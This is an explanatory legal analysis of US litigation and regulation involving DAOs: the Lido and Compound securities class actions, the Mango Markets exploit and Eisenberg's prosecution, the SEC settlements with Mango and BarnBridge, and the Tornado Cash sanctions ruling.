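The Supreme Court defined who counts as a seller, or statutory seller, in *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988). Maurice Dahl had invested in Billy Pinter's oil and gas venture and recommended it to friends and relatives, who lost their money as well. The Court held that a seller is either the person who transfers the security or someone who successfully solicits its purchase at least partly to serve their own financial interests or those of the security's owner. A person who gives friends free advice purely to help them is therefore not a seller.

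Samuels alleged that Lido solicited purchases in several ways. Jacob Blish, whom the DAO paid to develop its business, worked with exchanges to get LDO listed and urged the public to ask for listings. Staff announced each new listing on social media, and Lido's Twitter account reported jumps in the token's price, including a 53% rise in a week. Chhabria concluded that these actions could plausibly amount to encouraging people to buy.

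The defendants replied that Samuels never claimed to have seen any of these posts. Chhabria relied on a 2022 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which held that a seller can solicit the public through mass communications and that buyers need not show they relied on them. He reasoned that if buyers need not have relied on the communications, it makes little sense to require that they saw them. On his reading, "successfully" means only that somebody bought the security. This makes the rule easy to apply to a class of thousands, but it weakens the connection between the solicitation and the sale, because the DAO would count as the seller even if Samuels had bought LDO on a friend's tip.

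According to a16z, Lido also lacked the necessary motive, because someone who solicits a sale must gain something from that particular sale, such as a commission, and Lido benefited only from a higher price in general. Chhabria answered that the Supreme Court had given commissions as an example and had not excluded other interests. Lido and its investors held large amounts of LDO, which they could sell only if other people wanted it. He said a New York case, in which buyers of scam tokens had sued the developers and backers of the Uniswap exchange, was different because Samuels was suing the organisation that had issued the token.

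Samuels relied partly on Lido's invitations to take part in its governance, which required owning LDO. Samuels also alleged that customers who keep LDO on exchanges such as Gemini cannot vote with it, which weakens this argument. A buyer could move the tokens to a private wallet and vote from there, but Samuels did not claim to have done so. The posts about prices and listings are better evidence that Lido solicited people like Samuels.

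Finally, the defendants argued that the law covers only public offerings, in which an issuer sells a new security to the public, and not later trades between investors. They cited *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), in which the Supreme Court had limited the neighbouring section 12(a)(2) in this way. But Chhabria noted that section 12(a)(2) covers sales by means of a "prospectus or oral communication", while the registration rule behind section 12(a)(1) covers sales through a "prospectus or otherwise". Section 4 of the Act also exempts many ordinary resales from the registration rule, which would be unnecessary if the rule never applied to resales.

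Chhabria's reading is persuasive, but the defendants still have a good argument. One exemption in section 4 covers transactions by anyone other than the issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. The defendants could claim that Samuels's purchase was an ordinary trade between two customers of an exchange. Samuels would answer that the issuer took part by soliciting the purchase. The defendants had not yet relied on the exemption, and they would have to prove that it applies.

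A claim that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail once a court looks at the evidence. Dfinity, a Swiss nonprofit foundation, faced a similar class action over its governance token, ICP. The section 12(a)(1) claim survived four rounds of motions to dismiss, but a California judge then gave Dfinity summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. An appeal court upheld the ruling on 30 January 2026, according to *Dfinity's Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026) by Cravath, the firm that represented Dfinity. Cravath explains that the plaintiffs' theory relied on a market maker, a firm that constantly buys and sells a token to keep trading going. The trial judge rejected the theory that the market maker was Dfinity's agent and that the market maker's customers had therefore bought directly from Dfinity.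 The claim in Samuels does not depend on that theory, because it rests on solicitation.

Suing the exchange instead of the issuer would probably not have worked any better. Law360's *Coinbase Largely Beats Crypto Buyers' Securities Suit* reports that a Manhattan federal judge found Coinbase was not a statutory seller in the great majority of trades on its platform. The buyers can continue their suit only over orders that Coinbase filled from its own stock of tokens.

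### Whether a forum post could make someone liable

Miles Jennings, the general counsel of a16z's cryptocurrency business, responded to Chhabria's ruling by warning that "any DAO participation (even posting in a forum) could be sufficient" to make members liable for one another's actions, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. The headline was wrong because a federal judge, not the state of California, made the ruling, and he held nobody liable.

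Van der Heyden told DL News that a16z's reaction was overblown. He pointed out that Chhabria had only let the case proceed and had accepted that the evidence might show the firms were not partners, and that other judges need not follow the ruling.

Van der Heyden was right about the stage of the case, but that does not fully answer Jennings, who had said only that participation "could" be enough. Chhabria's reasoning is a better answer. He wrote that LDO holders do not automatically join the partnership, because not all of them can meaningfully take part in governance. Each firm that stayed in the case had spent at least $25 million or owned a tenth of the tokens, and had allegedly helped to run Lido or promised to. Somebody with 132 tokens who posts an opinion on the forum has far fewer votes and no such role in running Lido. Under the CFTC's test in the Ooki DAO case, though, a single vote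 by that person would have been enough.

Jennings was right to worry about large investors. A significant part of the case against a16z and Dragonfly was what they had written about their plans, and Chhabria counted a16z's opinion on Lido's direction as participation. The forum posts of a fund with $70 million of tokens can therefore become evidence. Chhabria also left open the possibility that every voter is a partner, so the ruling does not guarantee that small holders are safe from liability.

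The participation test may encourage investors to say less in public. Robot escaped partly because Samuels could find so little about what it had done. But silence helps only until the two sides exchange documents, when an investor that had directed a DAO by private message would look worse than one that had done so openly. A fund that wants certainty would do better to insist on a legal wrapper before it invests. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recommends the same to protect later buyers, who might otherwise take on an organisation's old debts. The California rule that protects new partners from earlier debts reduces this danger but does not remove it.

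Paradigm and a16z also argued that Congress had meant to leave partners out of section 12 of the Securities Act, because section 11, on false registration statements, expressly makes an issuer's partners liable and section 12 does not mention them. Chhabria agreed that a partner does not violate section 12 just by being a partner. But the partnership can violate it, and California law then makes the partners pay the partnership's debt, as it would if the partnership had failed to pay its rent. Partners can avoid this by registering as a limited liability partnership, which Lido's founders had not done.

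### Compound's investors as sellers

*Houghton v. Leshner*, the Compound case, began on 8 December 2022. The judge was William Orrick, who was also hearing the Ooki DAO case at the time. He refused to dismiss the lawsuit on 20 September 2023, and Chhabria borrowed heavily from his reasoning a year later.

Amanda Houghton and two other buyers had alleged that the defendants solicited purchases of COMP. Orrick found this plausible, Blockworks reported in *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed*. He pointed to allegations that the investors had helped to design and govern the DAO, worked to bring COMP to exchanges and commented on it in public. The buyers also alleged payments to exchanges to carry promotional videos. Orrick left the limits of each defendant's liability, including whether a partner who joined late could owe less, to be decided later on the evidence.

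This gave the Compound buyers an advantage over Samuels, who conceded that the investors in Lido had not violated the Securities Act themselves. Samuels has no claim against those investors unless Lido DAO is a partnership and they are partners in it. The Compound buyers alleged that Compound's investors had taken part in the soliciting, so the buyers may be able to pursue some of those investors as sellers even if the partnership theory fails. They would then have to prove what each firm did to promote COMP, which is harder than proving that the DAO as a whole promoted it.

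Compound DAO did not appear in court. PacerMonitor, a website that copies court records, lists lawyers for every defendant except the DAO. Nearly two years after the case began, the buyers asked Orrick to approve alternative service on the DAO. On 8 October 2024 he extended the time for arguments and set a hearing for 13 November, but PacerMonitor's copy of the record does not show how he ruled. A refusal would have been surprising, because Orrick had let the CFTC serve Ooki DAO through an online forum and a help chat box (Morgan Lewis, *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box*, 2022), and Chhabria had allowed something similar against Lido in June 2024.

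Compound DAO's absence mattered less than Ooki DAO's had. The founders and investment firms had lawyers and a strong reason to contest the claim that COMP was a security, since they would owe the money if they lost. But they had no reason to protect the DAO's treasury, a problem Lido's holders had worried about.

### The attempt to move the cases to arbitration

In August 2024, twenty months into the Compound case, a16z asked Orrick to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Houghton had bought COMP on Coinbase, whose user agreement requires customers to arbitrate disputes. Such agreements often also ban class actions, and few people would pursue a claim worth a few hundred dollars on their own. Orrick refused, and a16z appealed.

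On 21 October 2025, in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC*, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld Orrick's decision on two grounds. The first was that a16z had waited too long to request arbitration. A party gives up a right to arbitrate if it knows of the right and deliberately acts as though it intends to stay in court. The firm said it could not have made its request until Houghton confirmed having accepted Coinbase's terms, which had happened only shortly before. The judges found that a16z had known all the important facts for much longer. Houghton's first complaint mentioned Coinbase, a16z had referred to this in its motion to dismiss fifteen months before its request, and Coinbase's agreement had contained an arbitration clause for over a decade.

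Meanwhile a16z had taken full part in the court case. After losing its motion to dismiss, it had asked Orrick to reconsider, answered the complaint, exchanged evidence requests with the buyers and filed counterclaims against them.

The judges also held that a16z had no right to arbitrate because it was not a party to the agreement, which repeatedly refers to disputes between "you and Coinbase". California law sometimes lets an outsider use an arbitration clause when the claim depends on the contract that contains it. The judges gave the example of passengers who booked through a travel agent and sued the airline for a refund. The airline could use the agent's arbitration clause because the passengers' claim depended on whether the agent had broken its own terms. Houghton's claim came from the Securities Act and did not depend on anything Coinbase had promised.

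The judges did not consider whether COMP was a security, whether Compound DAO was a partnership or whether a16z belonged to it. They marked the decision as not for publication, so it sets no precedent. It is still a useful sign for buyers who use exchanges, because its second ground would apply even to an investor that asked for arbitration on the first day of the case. The day before, the same court had reached a similar result in a case against Solana Labs, another token issuer, according to Donoho (2025), *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*.

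The San Francisco court had already rejected a similar request from the Lido defendants on 3 September 2025, ruling that they too had litigated for too long before asking for arbitration.

### Both cases to December 2026

In late 2024 the Compound buyers asked Orrick to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other buyers. Their last written argument was due on 30 December. The appeal over arbitration took most of 2025 and probably delayed his decision, because the Supreme Court had held in 2023 that a trial court must pause a case during an appeal of this kind.

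The buyers have some reason to hope the court will certify their class, because in 2025 federal courts in California and Florida partly certified classes in other cases over unregistered tokens. Donoho explains that these claims suit class actions because the buyers don't have to prove fraud, which often depends on what each person was told. Certification would greatly increase the pressure on the investors to settle.

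In January 2025 Susman Godfrey, a large litigation firm, asked to help lead the Lido case, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. This suggests that the firm thought the claim was worth a lot of money, though it is weak evidence of how a jury would see the claim. After Chhabria's 2024 ruling, it was still unclear whether Dolphin's appearance was enough to protect Lido DAO from a default.

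The defendants in both cases may now have a better argument that the tokens are not securities. In November 2024 Chhabria noted that nobody had seriously disputed that LDO was a security. Under the SEC's March 2026 reading of the law, a seller's promises count only if they reach the buyer by the time of the sale, so Lido could argue that Samuels's purchase was not an investment contract because he never claimed to have seen its posts. He did not need to have seen them for Lido to count as a seller. Samuels could answer that LDO holders can vote to pay themselves from the fees, which makes the token look more like a share in a business than a digital commodity. The SEC's view does not bind the judges, and neither judge appears to have ruled on the point.

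By early December 2026 there was no sign in either case of a decision on class certification, a summary judgment, a default judgment against the DAO, a settlement or a dismissal of the whole case. This is only moderate evidence that nothing had happened, because Law360's list of stories on the Lido case ends in January 2025 and misses the arbitration ruling of September 2025.

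## Mango Markets and BarnBridge: an attacker prosecuted and two DAOs that settled

Nobody stood trial for the thefts from The DAO and bZx, but Avraham Eisenberg was tried in New York in April 2024 for draining Mango Markets, a trading platform that a DAO governed. Four days after the attack, he had claimed responsibility and insisted that it was legal because the software allowed it. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation, but the judge overturned the verdict thirteen months later.

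In September 2024 Mango DAO, the organisation Eisenberg had drained, and two related companies settled SEC charges over the sale of Mango's governance token and the running of its platform. BarnBridge DAO, which sold a kind of digital bond, had settled with the SEC nine months earlier, in a case where the SEC also charged its two founders.

### Borrowing against a price he had set

Mango Markets ran on the Solana blockchain. Its users deposited digital currencies, bet on prices and borrowed from one another's deposits. The software set each user's borrowing limit based on the value of everything in the account, including profits on bets that were still open. Mango's governance token, MNGO, traded so rarely that a few million dollars could move its price a long way.

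The figures here come from the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) in its civil case against Eisenberg. They are allegations, but he defended the trades as legal rather than denying that they happened.

On 11 October 2022 Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. One account then sold the other a perpetual futures contract on 488 million MNGO, nearly all the MNGO in circulation, at 3.8 cents each. A perpetual futures contract is a bet on a price with no end date, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Eisenberg was on both sides, so at first the bet could not make or lose him money overall. It would have been hard to find a stranger willing to sell a contract that large.

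That evening he began buying MNGO tokens themselves, mostly on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle, a program that feeds outside information to smart contracts. In about 20 minutes he bought some 4.5 million tokens at rising prices. The price peaked at 91 cents, so the tokens cost him at most about $4 million. The price Mango used to value his contract rose to 54 cents.

| Moment | Price on Mango | Account that bought the contract | Account that sold it |
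|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchases | 3.8 cents | $0 | $0 |
| At the peak | 54 cents | $245 million profit | $245 million loss |
| After he stopped buying | About 2 cents | $9 million loss | $9 million profit |

At the peak, the software credited the first account with a $245 million profit and let it borrow against that profit. Eisenberg withdrew about $116 million in 19 transactions, which emptied the platform. Prosecutors put the figure at about $110 million. The other account had a matching loss but only $5 million to cover it, and he could abandon that account. Once he stopped buying, the price collapsed and the profit that secured the loan disappeared.

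The attacker exploited a weakness in Mango's settings, which let one person bet on almost the whole supply of a token and then borrow against a price they could cheaply push up. He stole no keys and found no programming error like the one in The DAO.

### The vote to let him keep $49 million

Soon after the MNGO sale in 2021, the token holders created a seven-member Upgrade Council, which included the platform's creators and could change the software without asking anyone else. A majority of the council shut the platform down the day after the attack, and some members negotiated with a person who claimed to be the attacker, both without a vote by the token holders.

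On 13 October the negotiators put their deal to a vote of MNGO holders. The attacker would send back some of the money within 12 hours of the vote opening and more within 12 hours of the deal passing. Mango would combine this with money from its treasury to repay all depositors. In return, MNGO holders would waive any claims, and would not pursue a criminal investigation or try to freeze the money he kept.

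Holders of 9.46% of the tokens voted for the deal and holders of 0.33% voted against. Two council members who had taken part in the negotiations cast more than half of the votes in favour. Mango's published rules required a majority and at least 2% of the supply, so those two could have passed the deal without anyone else. Blockworks' *DAO behind Mango Markets votes for SEC settlement* reports that a vote on Eisenberg's offer failed, but that vote was probably on an earlier proposal, because he sent most of the money only after this one passed.

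Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $49 million. After allowing for his deposits and the tokens he had bought, he was probably at least $35 million ahead.

The vote did not protect Eisenberg from prosecution, because the US government prosecutes federal crimes in its own name and a victim's promise does not bind it. Agents arrested him on 26 December 2022, when he returned to Puerto Rico after leaving the country. The promise could also have put the people who made it at legal risk. Mango Labs, one of the companies that developed the platform, had its main office in California, where it is a crime to take money in exchange for not pursuing an offence, although recovering stolen property is arguably different.

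The waiver of civil claims probably gave the attacker little more protection. If Mango DAO was an association or a partnership, its vote might have given up the organisation's own claims. But the missing money had belonged to depositors, and those who held no MNGO had not agreed to the waiver. Courts can also cancel an agreement that one side accepted under duress, and the attacker was holding the depositors' money while he bargained. Mango Labs sued him despite the vote.

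The deal worked fairly well as a way of getting money back, though. It recovered nearly three-fifths of what Eisenberg had taken, and the holders gave up little that a court would have enforced.

### "The code allowed it" before a jury

On 15 October 2022, Eisenberg publicly described his trades as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* reports that his lawyers likewise told the jury the trades were a "successful, legal trading strategy", and argued that he could not have broken the law because Mango had allowed them.

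Someone claiming to be The DAO's attacker had made a similar argument in 2016, but Eisenberg's was stronger because Mango's software had not malfunctioned. It correctly read the price on other exchanges, applied its lending rule and paid what the rule allowed.

Prosecutors replied that he had created the price to take other people's deposits. "The more he pumped, the more he could steal," they told the court. After a trial of about a week, the jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, which is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception.

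### Why the judge undid the verdict

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had tried the case in the wrong district. The US Constitution entitles defendants to a trial in the district where the crime took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and Subramanian held that the evidence did not connect the commodities offences closely enough with the New York district where the trial was held. The ruling did not mean that the trades were lawful. The Supreme Court decided in 2023 that prosecutors may retry a defendant after a trial in the wrong district, so in principle they could bring these charges again in another district.

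Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had lied to anyone. Prosecutors argued that borrowing implies a promise to repay, which Eisenberg never intended to do. Subramanian answered that Mango had no terms of service and did not require users to promise anything. In a passage quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he wrote, "There was just the word 'borrow'", and suggested that the button could as easily have read "access collateral".

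Prosecutors also argued that by pressing the button Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that Eisenberg had made no statement about its value, because the platform measured the value itself, and that the figure it used was the real one at that moment. This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Other exchanges were quoting that price, but Eisenberg had spent 20 minutes pushing it up. Market manipulation law covers misleading people through a price, but Subramanian vacated Eisenberg's conviction for that because of where the trial took place.

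The acquittal therefore supports a narrower claim than "the code allowed it". WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can matter because they shape what its users expect of one another. But Subramanian judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and did not treat Mango's functions as relevant to them. Eisenberg needed those purchases to borrow the money, so the defence covered only half of the scheme.

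The outcome also depended on Mango's lack of terms, which helped the attacker. In the bZx case, the DAO's terms could not protect it from its customers because they had never accepted them. If a platform made each borrower agree to repay and not to manipulate prices, prosecutors would have a promise to point to.

### The government's appeal

Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, and filed their argument on 22 December 2025. They can appeal because the jury had already convicted him of wire fraud, and a win would restore that verdict without a second trial.

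They argue that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intention to repay. They also say that Subramanian ignored Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan. They add that a person can commit fraud without signing a contract, and that courts regularly uphold convictions of people who made false promises informally.

The user guide is probably their best evidence, because it contradicts the idea that the word "borrow" stood alone. But a defence lawyer could also use the rule about the ratio. On many lending platforms, a borrower whose collateral falls too far does not have to pay the rest of the debt, because the software sells the collateral and closes the account. If Mango's users understood borrowing that way, leaving a loan unpaid broke no promise, even if the lenders lost money.

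Prosecutors also object to the idea that a blockchain makes the case special. They compare Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could change or pause it, "as they did in response to Eisenberg's scheme". This is true of Mango, whose council had closed the platform within a day. The comparison with banks does less to prove that Eisenberg lied, because a bank's customers have normally signed something.

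The Second Circuit appeared not to have decided the appeal by early December 2026. When prosecutors filed their argument, Eisenberg was serving four years in prison for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him. He had pleaded guilty to that charge.

Akin Gump's *A Fractured Framework* describes three more actions against Eisenberg, by the CFTC, the SEC and Mango's own side. The SEC asked for an injunction, a penalty and the return of his gains. His acquittal does not defeat these cases, because civil cases have a lower standard of proof. The SEC's main claim, that he misled the market for MNGO, also does not depend on what he told Mango when he pressed a button. But the SEC must show that MNGO was a security, while the CFTC does not. It is unclear what had become of any of the three actions by December 2026.

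### Mango DAO as a defendant

To win its case against Eisenberg, the SEC had to show that MNGO buyers had relied on other people's work, as the Howey test requires, so it described in detail how little ordinary holders controlled. About ten creators had received as many tokens as the public had bought. Thousands held MNGO, but on average only five to ten wallets voted on a proposal. The vote that set up the Upgrade Council passed with 2.29% of the supply in favour, and two of the creators cast at least 70% of those votes.

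These allegations, made in January 2023, treated Mango's investors as victims of Eisenberg's manipulation. On 27 September 2024 the SEC filed a settled case against three organisations behind Mango, alleging that they too had broken the law. The SEC's *Mango Labs, LLC, Mango DAO, and Blockworks Foundation* (2024) sets out the charges against each. The Blockworks Foundation is a Panamanian body that helped to develop the platform.

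Mango DAO and the foundation were charged with selling MNGO without registering it. The sale raised more than $70 million in August 2021. Mango had said that Americans could not take part, but several American residents received tokens anyway, including some of the platform's creators. The foundation and Mango Labs faced a separate charge of acting as unregistered brokers, for allegedly recruiting users, advising them on investments, helping them open accounts and handling their money.

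All three agreed to injunctions without admitting or denying the allegations. Together they agreed to pay nearly $700,000 in penalties, about 1% of what the token sale had raised. They also promised to destroy their own MNGO, to ask trading platforms to remove the token, and never to ask a platform to list it again.

Destroying the tokens may have been the larger sanction for the DAO, because the original plan gave its treasury 90% of all MNGO, which it could have sold or used to pay people. Removing MNGO from exchanges also hurts the ordinary buyers whom the registration rules are meant to protect, because they have fewer places to sell. The SEC's announcement (2024) mentions no repayment to them.

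The DAO voted in August 2024 to accept the settlement. When Blockworks reported on the vote, all 295 million votes cast so far were in favour, equal to about 3% of the maximum token supply that Mango had planned in 2021. Mango's proposals were executable code, so a vote could in principle release money from the treasury directly. Someone must still have signed a court document for the DAO, but the SEC's announcement does not name that person.

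The settlement also names none of the creators. Jorge Tenreiro, who then led the SEC's cryptocurrency unit, said that calling something a DAO "does not change the reality of who is behind a project". The SEC had alleged that a handful of creators dominated Mango's votes, but it charged only the DAO and two legal entities and did not explain why. One plausible reason is that the registered entities were defendants with names and addresses, so the SEC did not need to prove what each creator had done.

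The CFTC also investigated Mango. According to CryptoSlate's *Mango DAO, Blockworks Foundation settle SEC charges for $700K*, a Mango proposal in September 2024 would have ended the investigation for $500,000, again without an admission. It is unclear whether the CFTC accepted.

### BarnBridge and its two founders

BarnBridge's main product was SMART Yield. Customers deposited digital currencies in a pool, which earned interest by lending them on other platforms. Each customer chose between a "Senior" bond, which paid a fixed return, and a "Junior" bond, which took whatever was left.

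Suppose customers put $80 into Senior bonds paying 4% and $20 into Junior bonds. If the pool earns 5%, or $5, the Senior holders get $3.20 and the Junior holders share the remaining $1.80, a return of 9%. If the pool earns only 3%, the Senior holders still get $3.20, and the Junior holders make up the missing 20 cents from their deposits.

Customers put more than $509 million into SMART Yield, and BarnBridge charged them fees. Its white paper, published by co-founder Tyler Ward, compared the safety of SMART Yield bonds to that of highly rated conventional debt. On 22 December 2023 the SEC announced that BarnBridge DAO, Ward and co-founder Troy Murray had settled charges that they sold the bonds without registering them and ran the pools as unregistered investment companies. The SEC's *BarnBridge DAO Agrees to Stop Unregistered Offer and Sale of Structured Finance* (2023) gives the amounts.

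| | BarnBridge, December 2023 | Mango, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Gave up nearly $1.5 million of its sales proceeds | Shared nearly $700,000 in penalties with the two entities |
| Related entities | None charged | Mango Labs and Blockworks Foundation |
| Founders or creators | $125,000 each for Ward and Murray | None charged |
| Other terms | Stop offering the bonds | Destroy their MNGO and ask exchanges to remove it |

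In its investment company charge, the SEC connected alleged violations by software to the people behind it. K&L Gates' *SEC's Settlement With BarnBridge DAO* (2024) explains that the SEC treated each pool, a set of smart contracts, as the issuer of securities. A pool cannot register itself, and according to the DeFi Education Fund, the SEC alleged that the DAO had "caused" the pools to break the law. The orders forbade all three respondents, including Ward and Murray as individuals, from committing or causing such violations.

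K&L Gates criticises the SEC for assuming that everything in the pools was a security, including stablecoins. The SEC did not explain this assumption, but the charge depends on it, because an entity of this kind must normally hold more than 40% of its assets in securities to count as an investment company. A defendant who had gone to court would probably have challenged the assumption first.

The SEC included the founders, Ward and Murray, because it considered them "de facto executives" who drew salaries from the DAO, hired its programmers and oversaw its website. They also held large amounts of its governance token, BOND. CoinDesk's *SEC Blasts Purportedly Decentralized DAOs in $1.7M Settlement With BarnBridge* (2023) quotes the SEC's finding that every proposal the DAO approved "needed, and received, Ward and Murray's votes to reach a quorum", the minimum number of votes for a valid result.

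This is much better evidence of control than the single vote that satisfied the CFTC's test in the Ooki DAO case, because it describes two people whose votes the organisation needed.

Charging both the DAO and its founders also made practical sense. The DAO had collected the fees, so it was the natural source of the $1.5 million. But its only staff and officers were people Ward and Murray had hired, and an order against the DAO alone would have left the two founders free to sell the same product under a different name. If the order had covered only the founders, whoever took control of the DAO next would have had its treasury and software.

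The founders also arranged the DAO's settlement. In July 2023 the lawyer Douglas Park told members on the DAO's chat server that the SEC was investigating, that work on the products should stop and that nobody should be paid. The Block's *BarnBridge DAO votes over response to SEC probe* (2023) reports that in October holders voted on whether to authorise Ward and Murray to do everything necessary to comply with the SEC's order, whether to pay the money demanded and whether to sell tokens. The vote on selling tokens suggests that the DAO lacked the cash. If the usual quorum applied, Ward and Murray must have voted to appoint themselves.

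### What the regulator could prove by settling

The SEC issued the BarnBridge orders itself, so no judge reviewed their findings. The Mango settlement needed a judge's approval, but a judge in New York reviewing such a settlement decides whether its terms are fair and reasonable, not whether the allegations are true. K&L Gates notes that the BarnBridge settlement sets no binding precedent.

The payments are also weak evidence of guilt. Paying its share of $700,000 may well cost a DAO less than hiring lawyers for a trial, and settling avoids the evidence gathering that could expose its members' names. Ward and Murray each paid $125,000 to end an investigation that had already stopped their work.

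The settlements show that an unregistered DAO can make a collective decision about a legal case and carry it out. Ooki DAO's members never managed this, and Lido's holders managed it only by authorising a company to speak for them. The settlements leave open what kind of legal group a DAO is, because neither Mango nor BarnBridge contested the point. The SEC did not claim that ordinary holders owed anything, and the creators it left out of the Mango case have not been cleared of wrongdoing.

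The SEC's new reading of Howey in March 2026 would probably not have changed the status of BarnBridge's bonds. They promised interest on a deposit, and the SEC had classed them as securities under a separate test for notes. The effect on MNGO is less certain. Mango had published a plan for developing the platform before the sale, which would still help to show that the original buyers were relying on its creators. But the SEC now accepts that a token can outlast the promises made when it was sold, which would make it harder to justify asking exchanges to remove MNGO three years after the sale.

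## Tornado Cash and Uniswap: software that nobody could change

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital money came from, ran on smart contracts that its founders made permanently unchangeable in 2020. By contrast, Mango's council could shut its platform within a day, and Ooki DAO's voters controlled its software. The US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the sanctions could not lawfully cover code that nobody can own.

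That ruling did not protect the people who wrote the code. Dutch judges convicted one Tornado Cash founder of money laundering in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another on one of three charges in 2025. Traders who had lost money on fraudulent tokens sued the developer of Uniswap, whose main contracts also cannot be changed, but US judges dismissed their claims.

### Hiding a payment in a crowd

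Anyone who links a person to an Ethereum address can see what that address holds and whom it has paid. Some people have good reasons to prevent this. Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to give money to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and Kevin Vitale began using it after somebody linked his digital currency to his physical address. Thieves also want to hide their transactions, because investigators can use the public record to follow stolen ether from one address to the next.

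Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov were among the developers who released Tornado Cash in 2019. It consisted mainly of pools, which are smart contracts that each accept deposits of a fixed amount. Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, described how they work in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). A user sends 100 ether to the 100-ether pool and receives a secret key. Later the user presents the key, and the pool pays 100 ether to a new address. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer who sees one withdrawal has a one-in-five chance of guessing whose it is, and with 1,000 depositors the chance falls to one in 1,000. Deposits by lawful users therefore also make stolen money harder to trace.

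A new address holds no ether to pay the network's transaction fee, and sending it some from the old address would reveal the link between the two. Third parties called relayers therefore paid the fee and deducted it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal. In Willett's simplified example, the network, the relayer and a registry of relayers each take 1 ether, so a user who withdraws 100 receives 97. The registry passed its share to holders of TORN, the governance token, who had locked up their tokens to vote.

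At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants and permanently gave up that power over at least twenty contracts. They then announced a DAO, whose votes could start new projects and change some optional features but could not affect the pools.

| Part | What it did | Who could change it after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid out to anyone with a valid key | Nobody |
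| Voting contract | Locked up TORN so that its holders could vote | The DAO |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected a fee for voters | The DAO on paper, and the founders' company in practice, according to Dutch judges |
| Website | Gave users an easy way to reach the pools | The founders' company, according to the same judges |

The last two rows come from the judgment against Pertsev, as Bitcoin Magazine reported in *Developing financial privacy tools was today criminalized by the Dutch court*. The company was called PepperSec.

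### The sanctions of August 2022

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons, which barred Americans from using the service or dealing in its property. The main reason, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), was that the Lazarus Group, a hacking team sponsored by North Korea, had used the service to launder more than $455 million from a single theft. The Treasury also said that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to set up effective controls against criminals.

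The Treasury put the total laundered through Tornado Cash since 2019 at more than $7 billion. That figure is probably too high, and may be the total of all funds that passed through the pools. Dutch judges who looked at the same three years counted $2.2 billion of ether from crime, and US prosecutors later gave a figure of more than $1 billion.

OFAC first listed the Tornado Cash website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, including at least twenty that nobody could change. Three months later it replaced that listing with one that described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO.

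The pools kept running regardless, so North Korean hackers could still withdraw their ether, while law-abiding Americans with money in a pool had to ask OFAC for a licence to get it back. Since anyone can send ether to an address without its owner's agreement, an American could even break the rules by receiving an unsolicited payment from Tornado Cash.

### Why the pools were not property

Six users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. The law behind the sanctions, passed in 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an "interest". The Treasury therefore had to identify a foreign person or organisation with an interest in some property. In August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman, in Texas, ruled that it had. RUSI's *No Place to Hide* explains that Pitman treated each smart contract as a legal contract, even if nobody could change it,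 and decided that the fees it generated gave the DAO an interest in it.

On 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed the decision. Willett, who wrote for the court, dealt only with whether the pools were property. He reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people from using it. Nobody could keep others from using the pools. Their creators could not alter or delete them, and anyone with an internet connection could still use them despite the sanctions.

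OFAC's regulations count contracts and services as property, so the Treasury argued that the pools were both. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, whereas someone who puts ether into a pool that nobody can change deals only with a program. Pitman had compared the pools to vending machines, which make a standing offer to anyone who passes. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. He also thought that a service implied human effort and that the pools were closer to a tool.

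The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett objected that the fees came from the relayer registry, a separate, changeable contract, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreign holder had locked up TORN to collect them. The separation is rather artificial, since relayers had customers only because the pools existed. But the result doesn't depend on it, because Willett's main point was that the pools had no owner, and people can profit from something without owning it.

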